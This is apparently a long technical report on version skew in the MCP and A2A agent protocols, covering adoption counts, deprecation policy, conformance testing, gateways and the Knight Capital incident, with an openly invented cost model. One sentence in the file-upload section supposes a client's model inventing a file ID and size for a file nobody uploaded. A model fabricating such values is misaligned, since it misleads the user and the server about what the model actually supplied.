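A patch helps only the programs whose owners install it, and when old versions keep working, owners have little reason to hurry. When GitHub (2026) announced early support for MCP's July 2026 revision, it told users they had no urgent work to do because the main SDKs had all kept compatibility with older versions. This compatibility spares people a forced cutover, but it also means old and new versions can coexist for years.

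### 95 of 341 clients

The first large count of MCP software dates from the summer of 2025, a few months after Streamable HTTP replaced the older transport based on server-sent events (SSE). Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected listings from six online directories for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. After they removed duplicates, empty projects and inactive copies, 8,401 projects remained (8,060 servers and 341 clients).

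As of August 2025, 339 of the study's 341 clients could use the stdio transport, but only 95 (27.9 per cent) could use Streamable HTTP. The study has no equivalent count for servers.

The study's figures for the deprecated SSE transport are harder to interpret. In one place Guo and colleagues assign each client to a single protocol, 194 to SSE and 130 to stdio. Elsewhere they count 339 clients with stdio. Both counts could be right if the first covers each client's main transport and the second covers every transport it supports, but Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference. On either reading, about twice as many clients could use the deprecated transport as its replacement.

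MCP introduced the SSE transport in its first revision, in November 2024. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) correctly notes, the March 2025 revision replaced it with Streamable HTTP. Client developers had therefore had about five months to add Streamable HTTP, and more than a quarter of them had done so. Guo and colleagues call this a slow migration and blame inertia, but they mistakenly date the deprecation of SSE to November 2024, which would have given developers nine months.

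The study also reports that 21.9 per cent of the servers had been inactive for over a year, which can't be right as it stands. MCP was less than a year old, and the researchers' filter was supposed to exclude projects with no changes in the previous 12 months. If the figure were right, it would mean a lot of old software that nobody will ever upgrade.

### The official registry in August 2026

More recently, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. The servers came from MCP's official registry, where developers list servers for others to install. Only 308 of them declared the SSE transport.

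That is 2.1 per cent of the scanned servers, but most of the others have no remote address at all. Kraishan doesn't say how many use Streamable HTTP. The number can be worked out from the security results, though. The scanner flagged a serious weakness in 136 of the SSE servers, in 12.3 per cent of the Streamable HTTP servers and in 9.3 per cent of those without a remote address, for a total of 1,599 servers. If *x* is the number of Streamable HTTP servers:

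```
136 + 0.123x + 0.093(14,353 − 308 − x) = 1,599
x ≈ 5,200
```

The percentages are rounded, so the true number could be from about 5,000 to 5,500, which would make SSE servers between 5 and 6 per cent of the remote servers in the scan.

Few developers of old servers seem to have moved to the new transport. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, only 84 ever changed their declared transport. The registry's records begin in September 2025, six months after Streamable HTTP appeared, so most of its remote servers probably used the new transport from the start. Servers that began with SSE may stay on it until somebody turns them off.

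The remaining SSE servers also seem to be in worse condition. The scanner flagged a serious weakness in 44.2 per cent of them, nearly four times the rate for Streamable HTTP. Many of the scanner's findings are false alarms, so the gap is more informative than the rates themselves. Kraishan suggests that SSE is a sign of older, less maintained code. A client developer who keeps SSE support for the sake of old servers therefore keeps users connected to some of the most neglected servers.

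Tools and descriptions change far more often than transports do. Among the 8,900 servers, 40.6 per cent had at least one change that Kraishan classes as silent, where the identifiers stayed the same but the description or the destination changed. Most of these servers had a reworded description, which often means the same as the old one. But the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census misses any change in what a tool does. Either way, a mixed-version period for tools has no end date, because each new release starts another.

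### Who uses the July 2026 revision?

No one has published a count of the clients or servers that have adopted MCP's July 2026 revision. Anthropic reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, but the same SDK can support both old and new revisions, and an automated build system may download it hundreds of times a day.

The usual way of counting remote servers would now produce a wrong count. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers sent an `initialize` request to 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid reply. The same scan today would miss any server that supports only the July revision, because that revision has no `initialize` method. A dual-era server would reply but look like a legacy one. Researchers would also have to send `server/discover`, which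 would show what a server supports but not what its clients use.

Remote servers also come and go quickly. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security scan of servers on the public internet, 193 of the 464 servers found in one round were unreachable about three days later. The share of modern servers could therefore rise between two scans because old servers disappeared, even if nobody upgraded any.

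Some evidence points to mixed practice in authorization. Of 2,428 servers that used OAuth, Zhou and colleagues found 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which MCP had made optional in November 2025. This doesn't prove that those servers followed an old revision, since an operator may keep the feature for older clients. Some servers advertised the feature without really having it, and 50 returned "not found" when the researchers tried to register.

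Some applications also won't get support for new revisions through an SDK upgrade. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. Of the 1,710 it could classify, 324 (18.9 per cent) had their own client code and used no official SDK. One of them, ChatMCP, builds each `tools/call` message by hand. Its developer will have to write support for the July revision, or the application will stay on the old ones. The study counts projects with at least ten stars and doesn't weight them by number of users, so these applications could account for much more or much less than 18.9 per cent of the traffic.

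Only 37.2 per cent of the applications ask the user for approval before a tool runs. In the rest, a call whose meaning has changed takes effect before anyone sees it.

### Six pairings of A2A clients and servers

For A2A, a Google developer tested old and new versions together. In *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a client for version 0.3 and a client for 1.0 each contacted three servers, with these results:

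| | 0.3 server | 1.0 server, default settings | 1.0 server, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 client | Works | Fails | Works |
| 1.0 client | Works | Works | Works |

The new client reached the old server without special settings because the 1.0 SDK translates its messages. The only failure was a visible error about the card's missing `url` field. It occurred before the old client had sent the agent any messages, so there was nothing to undo.

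The post concludes that the ecosystem is "highly resilient". Only one of the six pairings fails, but the six won't be equally common. If half the clients and half the servers had upgraded and every operator had kept the default settings, a quarter of random exchanges would pair an old client with a new server and fail. If all the servers had upgraded and none of the clients, every exchange would fail. A company that controls both sides can avoid this by upgrading its clients first.

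The test agent was also too simple to reveal most silent misreadings. The client asked it about the role of protocols in an "agentic economy", and it returned "Hello from A2A Agent", as it does for every message. Its code doesn't read the question, so the test would have passed even if the compatibility layer had completely garbled the message. The agent also handled no files, required no login, and returned an error for any cancellation request.

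The sample code could also mislead an engineer taking an inventory during a migration. The old server's card has a `version` of 1.0.0, and the new server's card has 0.0.1. This field is the agent's own release number, but an engineer who mistook it for the protocol version would identify the old server as the new one and vice versa.

### Old copies of a card and late SDKs

Upgrading a server doesn't update copies of its agent card stored elsewhere. When an operator registers an A2A agent with Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for company agents, the platform stores its own copy of the card. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* warns that the operator must replace this copy after an upgrade.

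In the post's samples, the 0.3 agent takes requests at the server's root address, while the 1.0 agent takes them at `/a2a/jsonrpc`, even with compatibility switched on. A platform that relied on the old card would send its request to the root address and probably get a "not found" error. If the operator had kept the old address, the calls would go through, but the platform would keep using version 0.3 with no notice that 1.0 was available. The problem would surface only when the operator removed support for 0.3.

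MCP clients can hold outdated addresses too. Kraishan found 370 servers whose registry entries had changed to a different host under the same name, and MCP doesn't notify installed clients of such changes. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a client with the old address may still get answers if the owner has left the old server running.

Even an operator who wants to upgrade may have to wait for a library. During the four-month lag that Ghumare reports for A2A's JavaScript SDK, a company with Python servers and JavaScript clients couldn't have finished upgrading on stable software. If it had upgraded the servers promptly and kept the default settings, it would have locked out its JavaScript clients.

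### The eighth server at Knight Capital

The most expensive known case of old code acting on a reused field happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, a US stock trading firm. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. A flag in the order message switched Power Peg on. In July 2012, Knight's developers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code replaced Power Peg and reused its flag to mark orders for the new programme.

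The router ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers read the flag as intended and the eighth started Power Peg.

Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 developers moved the code that counted the filled shares. They didn't test Power Peg again, and it no longer stopped when an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

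Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because orders kept arriving with the flag set and those servers started Power Peg as well. The rollback would have been safe only if the senders had also stopped using the flag in its new sense. An MCP operator runs the same risk when rolling back a tool while clients still hold calls written for the newer release.

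Knight owned every machine involved and could compare the eight servers, but two companies whose agents disagree would each see only its own machines.

### 123 failed upgrades

Knight is a single, extreme case. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, SOSP 2021) covers a broader sample of 123 upgrade failures. Users reported them in eight widely used systems that run across many machines, such as the database Cassandra and the messaging system Kafka.

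Nearly two thirds of the failures happened because two versions made incompatible assumptions about the format or meaning of data. The data could be in messages between machines, or in files that old software had written and new software read. Stopping every machine and upgrading them all together doesn't prevent the failures involving files. An MCP server could have the same problem with a `requestState` that it created before an upgrade and gets back afterwards.

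None of the failures in the study needed more than three machines to reproduce, which suggests that developers could have found many of them with a small test. The study's testing tool found 20 new failures in four systems. Its program for comparing data formats across versions found over 800 incompatibilities that could lead to failures.

The sample consists of failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably under-represents silent misreadings. It also can't show how risky an upgrade is, because it doesn't count successful ones.

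### A slow migration and a coordinated upgrade, in numbers

Nobody has measured how often agents misread messages from another version, so the numbers below are invented. They only illustrate what the choice between a slow migration and a coordinated upgrade depends on.

Suppose a share *p* of all clients and servers has upgraded and they pair up at random. An exchange is mixed when a new client meets an old server or an old client meets a new server:

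```
mixed share = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)
```

If agents pair at random, half of all exchanges are between old and new versions when half the agents have upgraded. When 90 per cent have upgraded and the migration looks nearly finished, 18 per cent of exchanges are still mixed. Over a full migration at a steady rate, the average is one third.

With 1 million exchanges a month and a steady 12-month migration, 4 million of the 12 million exchanges would be between an old version and a new one. If receivers silently misread one in 1,000 of those, they would misread 4,000 exchanges over the year.

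Suppose instead that everyone upgrades on the same day, so no exchange mixes versions. Suppose also that the new release has a 10 per cent chance of containing a shared fault, which would corrupt 1 per cent of exchanges for a month until the maintainers fixed it. The expected number of misreadings is 1,000, a quarter of the figure for the slow migration, but the actual number would be either zero or, if the release has the fault, 10,000 in a single month.

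In general, with *N* exchanges a month:

```
slow migration:       N × (T / 3) × m
coordinated upgrade:  N × D × q × f
```

Here *T* is the length of the migration in months and *m* is the share of mixed exchanges that receivers misread. *D* is how many months the shared fault lasts, *q* is the chance that there is one, and *f* is the share of exchanges it affects. *N* appears in both lines, so the volume of traffic doesn't affect the ranking. Changing any one of the other five values far enough does:

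| Assumption | Value used above | Value at which the two paths tie |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the migration (*T*) | 12 months | 3 months |
| Mixed exchanges misread (*m*) | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| Time before a fix (*D*) | 1 month | 4 months |
| Chance of a shared fault (*q*) | 10% | 40% |
| Exchanges the fault affects (*f*) | 1% | 4% |

The misreading rate is probably the least certain of these figures. If most mismatches cause visible errors, as in the A2A test, the rate could be well below 0.025 per cent, and the slow migration would be the better option. The time before a fix could also easily exceed four months if the fault doesn't show up when two copies of the same SDK communicate.

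The model is too optimistic about both paths in some respects. A real migration may stall. If it stopped at 90 per cent, there would be 180 misreadings every month, or another 4,000 in just under two years. A real coordinated upgrade leaves some users behind. If 5 per cent of programs didn't upgrade, 9.5 per cent of exchanges would stay mixed and cause 1,140 misreadings in a year, slightly more than the number expected from the shared fault. A forced cutover would turn these misreadings into visible failures, but it would also cut those users off.

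Random pairing is another doubtful assumption. Many exchanges take place within one company, which can upgrade its own clients and servers together. If three quarters of exchanges were internal in this way, the slow migration would produce only 1,000 misreadings, the same number as the other path. The order of upgrades also matters. If all clients moved in the first six months and all servers in the next six, half of the year's exchanges would be mixed instead of a third, and misreadings would rise to 6,000.

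A slow migration also limits the damage from a shared fault. If the faulty release spread at the steady pace above and the maintainers fixed it after a month, about 8 per cent of that month's exchanges would have involved an upgraded program. The fault would cause roughly 800 misreadings instead of 10,000. However, the maintainers might take longer to hear about the fault because so few people would be using the release.

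Ten thousand misreadings in one month may do more harm than the same number spread over years, because support staff can't keep up and people lose trust in the whole system. If harm grew with the square of the monthly number, the coordinated upgrade would be about six times as harmful on average as the slow migration, even though it produces fewer misreadings. An operator of payment tools might reasonably prefer the slow migration for that reason. If even one misreading is intolerable, the coordinated upgrade looks better, because it usually causes none.

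### Has version skew caused a dispute between agents?

No one appears to have publicly traced a dispute between different owners' agents to version skew. Kim and Kang's reversed calls came from tests, and Knight's loss happened inside one firm.

This is weak evidence that such disputes are rare, because they would be hard to trace. *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 practitioners at eight companies. All 20 said the hardest part of repairing an MCP fault was finding where it had occurred, and 16 mentioned a lack of standard diagnostic tools. One said many internal tools hadn't yet adapted to the protocol, which caused compatibility problems with older systems. The interviews weren't about version skew, so they can't show how many of these faults it caused.

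Tracing is harder still when a request crosses both protocols, because developers monitor each layer separately, as Ghumare points out. Suppose a travel agent's software records a hotel booking as cancelled, while the hotel's software records only a change of date. Each company's log would show a valid message and a successful reply. Unless both logs also recorded the protocol revision and the tool's release, the companies would probably argue about who made the mistake without checking which versions they were each running.

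## Which rules and tools keep a revision from being misread?

Better logs would help two companies settle a dispute about versions, but only after a misreading has done damage. Protocol maintainers and operators can also act earlier. Some measures replace an unnoticed misreading with a visible error, some shorten the period when different versions are in use, and others only make that period easier to manage.

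### A year's notice for Roots, Sampling and Logging

Until 2026, MCP's maintainers had no rule for retiring a feature. They withdrew batching after twelve weeks but left the old SSE transport "deprecated" for over a year with no removal date. The Model Context Protocol policy that came with the July 2026 revision puts every core feature in one of three states:

| State | Meaning | What developers should do |
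|---|---|---|
| Active | Part of the current revision | Follow the specification |
| Deprecated | Still works, but scheduled for removal | Keep it out of new programs and move old ones off it |
| Removed | Absent from the next revision | Stop depending on it before adopting that revision |

A feature must stay deprecated for at least twelve months before the maintainers can remove it. They can shorten this period to ninety days if the feature has a security flaw that they can't fix in place, and either someone has published an advisory about the flaw or attackers are already exploiting it.

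Roots, Sampling and Logging were among the first features the policy covered. Roots lets a client specify which directories a server should work in, Sampling lets a server request text from the client's model, and Logging sends the server's log messages to the client. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists a replacement for each. Directories can go in tool arguments, a server can call a model provider directly, and logs can go to the standard error stream or a monitoring system.

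The twelve months run from the release of the revision, so the maintainers can remove these features only in a revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March and 28 September 2027 as the next two target dates, so the earliest opportunity is September, fourteen months after the deprecation. The maintainers may also wait much longer, because the policy sets a minimum length for the mixed-version period but no maximum. The policy shortens that period only if developers move because of the date.

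Developers have to hear about a deprecation before they can respond to it. The best-supported SDKs must mark deprecated functions in their code and should print a warning when a program uses one. Majeed and colleagues found hundreds of applications with hand-written client code, which would get neither. The policy leaves warnings inside protocol messages to a later proposal. A developer who rarely updates an SDK could also miss both notices by going straight from a release before the deprecation to one after the removal.

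Even a well-announced removal can cause a silent misreading. Suppose a file server searches only the directories a client lists through Roots, or the whole home folder if the client lists none. When the client's developer drops Roots as advised, the server starts reading private files, and neither program reports an error.

Developers could misread the policy too. The PHP SDK's page, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy*, says that removing a feature requires a separate proposal. The maintainers' announcement of the release candidate said the same. Under the final policy, the maintainers can decide to remove a feature without one while preparing a release, so a PHP developer who waits for a removal proposal may never see one.

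The maintainers haven't yet removed anything under this policy, so it is untested. In the revision that introduced it, they removed the handshake, sessions and the `ping` method without a notice period.

### Renamed fields in A2A

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, maintainers who rename a field add the new name and keep the old one, marked as deprecated, until the next major release. If they renamed a field in version 1.1, both names would normally last until 2.0. Developers would know that every 1.x release still has the old name, but not how many months they have to switch to the new one.

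This rule makes a mix of revisions easier to handle, but it doesn't specify which name takes precedence if the old and new names carry different values. Suppose the maintainers renamed `timeout` to `timeoutMs`, and a client sent both but updated only `timeoutMs` when the user changed the setting. An old server would then read the outdated limit, and a new server would read the current one.

The rule also applies only to names. It wouldn't require an overlap if the maintainers kept `timeout` but changed its unit, which would be more dangerous than a rename.

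### A test for every new requirement

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a conformance suite, a program that tests servers by acting as a client and clients by acting as a server. Under MCP's *SEP Guidelines*, a standards proposal that changes observable behaviour can't become final until the suite has a matching scenario and the proposal's sample implementation passes it. A separate file must list a check for every "must" and "should" in the proposal, or the reason there isn't one.

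A sample implementation shows only one way to read the text. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for this rule, tests written later sometimes revealed disagreements between SDKs that were both presented as compliant. Writing the test earlier can also expose an unclear sentence while it's still easy to change.

The test scenarios for `iss`, the parameter that identifies an authorization server, are precise. In one, the client must reject an address that matches the recorded issuer only after normalization. However, a pull request by Model Context Protocol (2026) excluded the two requirements that apply to authorization servers, because the suite couldn't yet carry out a login with one. Users need servers to send `iss` and clients to check it, but the suite tested only the clients.

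The suite reports faults like these, which would otherwise cause unnoticed misreadings, on the developer's own machine before any user depends on the program. But it checks only what the other party can observe, such as messages, HTTP statuses and the output of a local process. GitHub's `create_repository` tool could return a valid result whether the new repository was private or public, and the suite wouldn't check the repository itself. Kim and Kang's method, formation-consistent dispatch, is meant for changes like this that the suite can't detect.

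Unit errors are easier to catch in a client than in a server. To test a client, the suite could send a tool list with a `ttlMs` of 1,000 and check whether the client still relies on it a minute later. A faulty server that sends 300 for a five-minute lifetime is harder to catch, because 300 is also a valid number of milliseconds. The test would have to set the server's intended lifetime itself.

### What an SDK's grade includes

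The maintainers use the suite to grade official SDKs. The Model Context Protocol requirements set a minimum pass rate of 100 per cent for Tier 1 and 80 per cent for Tier 2, with no minimum for Tier 3. An SDK can lose its tier if its tests keep failing for four weeks.

An SDK's single grade covers both its client and its server, which can differ a lot. In August 2026, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server scenarios but only 10 of 50 client scenarios, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. Of the 40 failures, 38 involved OAuth, and the missing features included issuer checking. The SDK was in Tier 3, so a developer who saw only the tier would probably have underrated its server code. Fixing the OAuth failures alone would raise the client's score to 96 per cent, although Tier 2 also requires a stable release.

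Ruby's SDK was in Tier 3 in March 2026, when its server scored 83.3 per cent. It has since reached Tier 1, with full marks on both revisions that count. The grades may have encouraged that work, but it isn't possible to tell how much from one SDK.

A perfect score is weaker evidence of compatibility between versions than a developer might expect. The Model Context Protocol grading rules exclude tests of compatibility with older revisions unless the SDK claims to support those revisions. They also exclude extensions, experimental features, skipped tests and any test whose correctness is in dispute. The suite doesn't test SDKs against each other, so two that pass may still fail to connect. The PHP client that gives up when a legacy Rust server exits could be an example, because the old protocol rules don't specify how a server should handle an unknown request before the handshake.

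Tests also need a settled text, and the July 2026 revision kept changing after the maintainers had locked the release candidate. Under their new schedule, no features can be added in the last two and a half months before a release. SDK betas come out a month after that cutoff, and only critical fixes are allowed in the final month, each by a full vote. This should reduce the number of programs that declare the same revision date but follow different drafts.

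### Extensions with their own versions

An MCP extension is an optional addition to the core protocol, such as tasks for long-running work. Each has an identifier, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks`, and a client and server use the extension only if both declare it. In *Extensions*, Alexander (2025) argued that optional features don't need to share the core's version number, and that developers can improve them faster when they are versioned separately. For instance, maintainers can redesign tasks without affecting programs that never use them.

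The cost is a larger number of combinations. Suppose two core revisions are in use, along with three extensions that each have two versions. For any exchange, each extension can be off, on its old version or on its new one:

```
core revisions × (versions + 1)^extensions = 2 × 3³ = 54
```

Two core revisions without extensions give two sets of rules to test. The current rules in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* tie a mature extension's behaviour to the core revision, which limits how many combinations it adds. With three extensions, all of them mature, each would only be on or off, giving 2 × 2³ = 16 combinations. Less mature extensions can still change at any time.

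These rules also changed what an identifier means. Alexander's proposal required a new identifier for any incompatible change, so an old client wouldn't recognize it and would leave the extension off. Now the identifier normally stays the same. An extension that isn't yet mature should instead add a revision to its settings, and a client that doesn't recognize the revision should leave the extension off. This versioning rule can itself cause a silent misreading, because a client written under Alexander's rule doesn't check for a revision. It may recognize the identifier, ignore the new setting and use the extension in its old sense.

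An extension can also change the meaning of an ordinary tool. In a draft extension for file uploads, which the maintainers described in November 2026, a server marks an argument with `x-mcp-file` so that the client fills it in from a real file. A client without the extension ignores the mark and treats the argument as ordinary data. Its model might then invent a file ID and size for a file that nobody uploaded. Under the draft, the server should hide such tools from clients that don't declare the extension, or offer an alternative. Declaring extensions can prevent this kind of misreading only if the server acts on the declaration.

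### Translating A2A 1.0 for a 0.3 server

A company that can't upgrade an old agent can put a gateway in front of it to translate between protocol versions. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 to v0.3 Transcoder Policy* describes how to do this for A2A 1.0 clients that need to reach 0.3 servers. A2A's own SDK can also handle this pairing. If a 1.0 planning agent asks a 0.3 agent for the route from Leeds to York, the gateway converts the method name, roles, task states and message parts into the form each side uses.

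Translating a guarantee about timing is harder. Under 1.0, a server must wait for a task to finish, or to need input or authorization, before it replies, unless the client sets `return_immediately`. The nearest field in 0.3 was `blocking`, but a server was allowed to reply before a long task finished. If the client leaves out `return_immediately`, the gateway can send `blocking: true`, but it can't make the old server wait. If the server replies early with "working", the gateway can translate that status but has no result to return. A client that relies on the 1.0 rule might then tell its user that the agent found nothing.

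The gateway could keep checking the task and delay its reply until the route is ready, but it would then have to manage the task as well as translate messages. MuleSoft's list of conversions doesn't include this field, so a company should test a slow task before relying on the policy.

The policy returns an error where MuleSoft offers no translation. `ListTasks` fails because 0.3 has no equivalent in JSON-RPC. The policy also rejects all requests to set up push notifications, which an agent sends to an address the client chooses. This is probably wise, because the old agent could send those notifications directly to the client, and a 1.0 program might then receive "completed" instead of `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. The error lets the client's developer find the problem before a task depends on the notifications.

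MuleSoft tells companies to upgrade their servers to 1.0 at their own pace, and suggests removing the translator once every server has moved. This makes a mix of versions easier to manage but could prolong it, because owners have little reason to upgrade an old server that works through a gateway.

### Should a receiver accept mistakes?

A translator handles an older, documented version. Developers disagree more about whether a receiver should accept messages that break the rules. In the 1980 TCP specification, Postel gave the classic advice to be conservative in what you send and "liberal in what you accept from others". Engineers call this the robustness principle.

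The principle is attractive for MCP. When three popular clients appeared to send two dates in one version header, the Python SDK rejected the requests, and users lost their connections over a mistake they hadn't made and couldn't fix. A more tolerant server would have found a revision it supported among the dates and continued with that one.

Thomson and Schinazi argue against this habit in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, 2023). If most servers accept the list, the client's developer has no reason to fix the mistake, and other developers may copy it. Anyone who writes a new server must then accept lists too, although the specification describes a single date. The mistake has become part of the protocol without any agreement on what it means, so one server might choose the first date and another the latest.

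DNS is good evidence for this argument. A workaround for servers that ignored EDNS queries gave the servers' owners little reason to fix them until the largest DNS suppliers dropped the workaround together.

Thomson and Schinazi want maintainers to keep correcting both the specification and the programs, so that strict receivers can expose errors while they're still easy to fix. They acknowledge that this can exclude people who can't or won't upgrade. The argument is therefore strongest for new programs whose developers are still around, and weakest for software that its users can't replace, such as an old client in a hospital.

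Whether a receiver should accept a faulty message also depends on what it has to guess. If a server ignores an extra label that it doesn't need, the user loses nothing. If it guesses the unit of an ambiguous `timeout` on a payment, it may act on a meaning the client didn't intend, so an error would be safer. A server can also accept a harmless mistake and report it in its reply, so that the user stays connected and the developer has a chance to notice.

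### Meaningless values sent on purpose

Even strict receivers have to ignore some things they don't recognize, or nobody could add optional features. Developers can get this wrong for years without noticing, because nothing unfamiliar arrives until a new version comes out. RFC 8701 (Benjamin, 2020) describes a remedy called GREASE for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections.

When a browser opens a TLS connection, it lists the features it supports. The server should ignore any it doesn't know, but some servers broke the connection instead. GREASE reserves values that will never have a meaning, and browsers add a few of them at random to their lists. A faulty server then fails as soon as its developer tests it with such a browser, instead of years later when a real feature arrives.

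MCP could use the same idea in the list of revisions that a server returns to `server/discover`. A test server might add a date that the maintainers had promised never to use for a real revision. A correct client would skip it, but a client that simply chose the latest date would fail at once. Neither MCP nor A2A appears to have adopted anything like this. The idea wouldn't suit fields such as `resultType`, where clients must treat unknown values as invalid, because a random value would break correct clients.

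GREASE makes implementations that can't handle unknown values fail visibly and early, which makes it easier to mix versions later. It wouldn't have revealed the change in GitHub's `create_repository`, because both releases recognized the `private` field.
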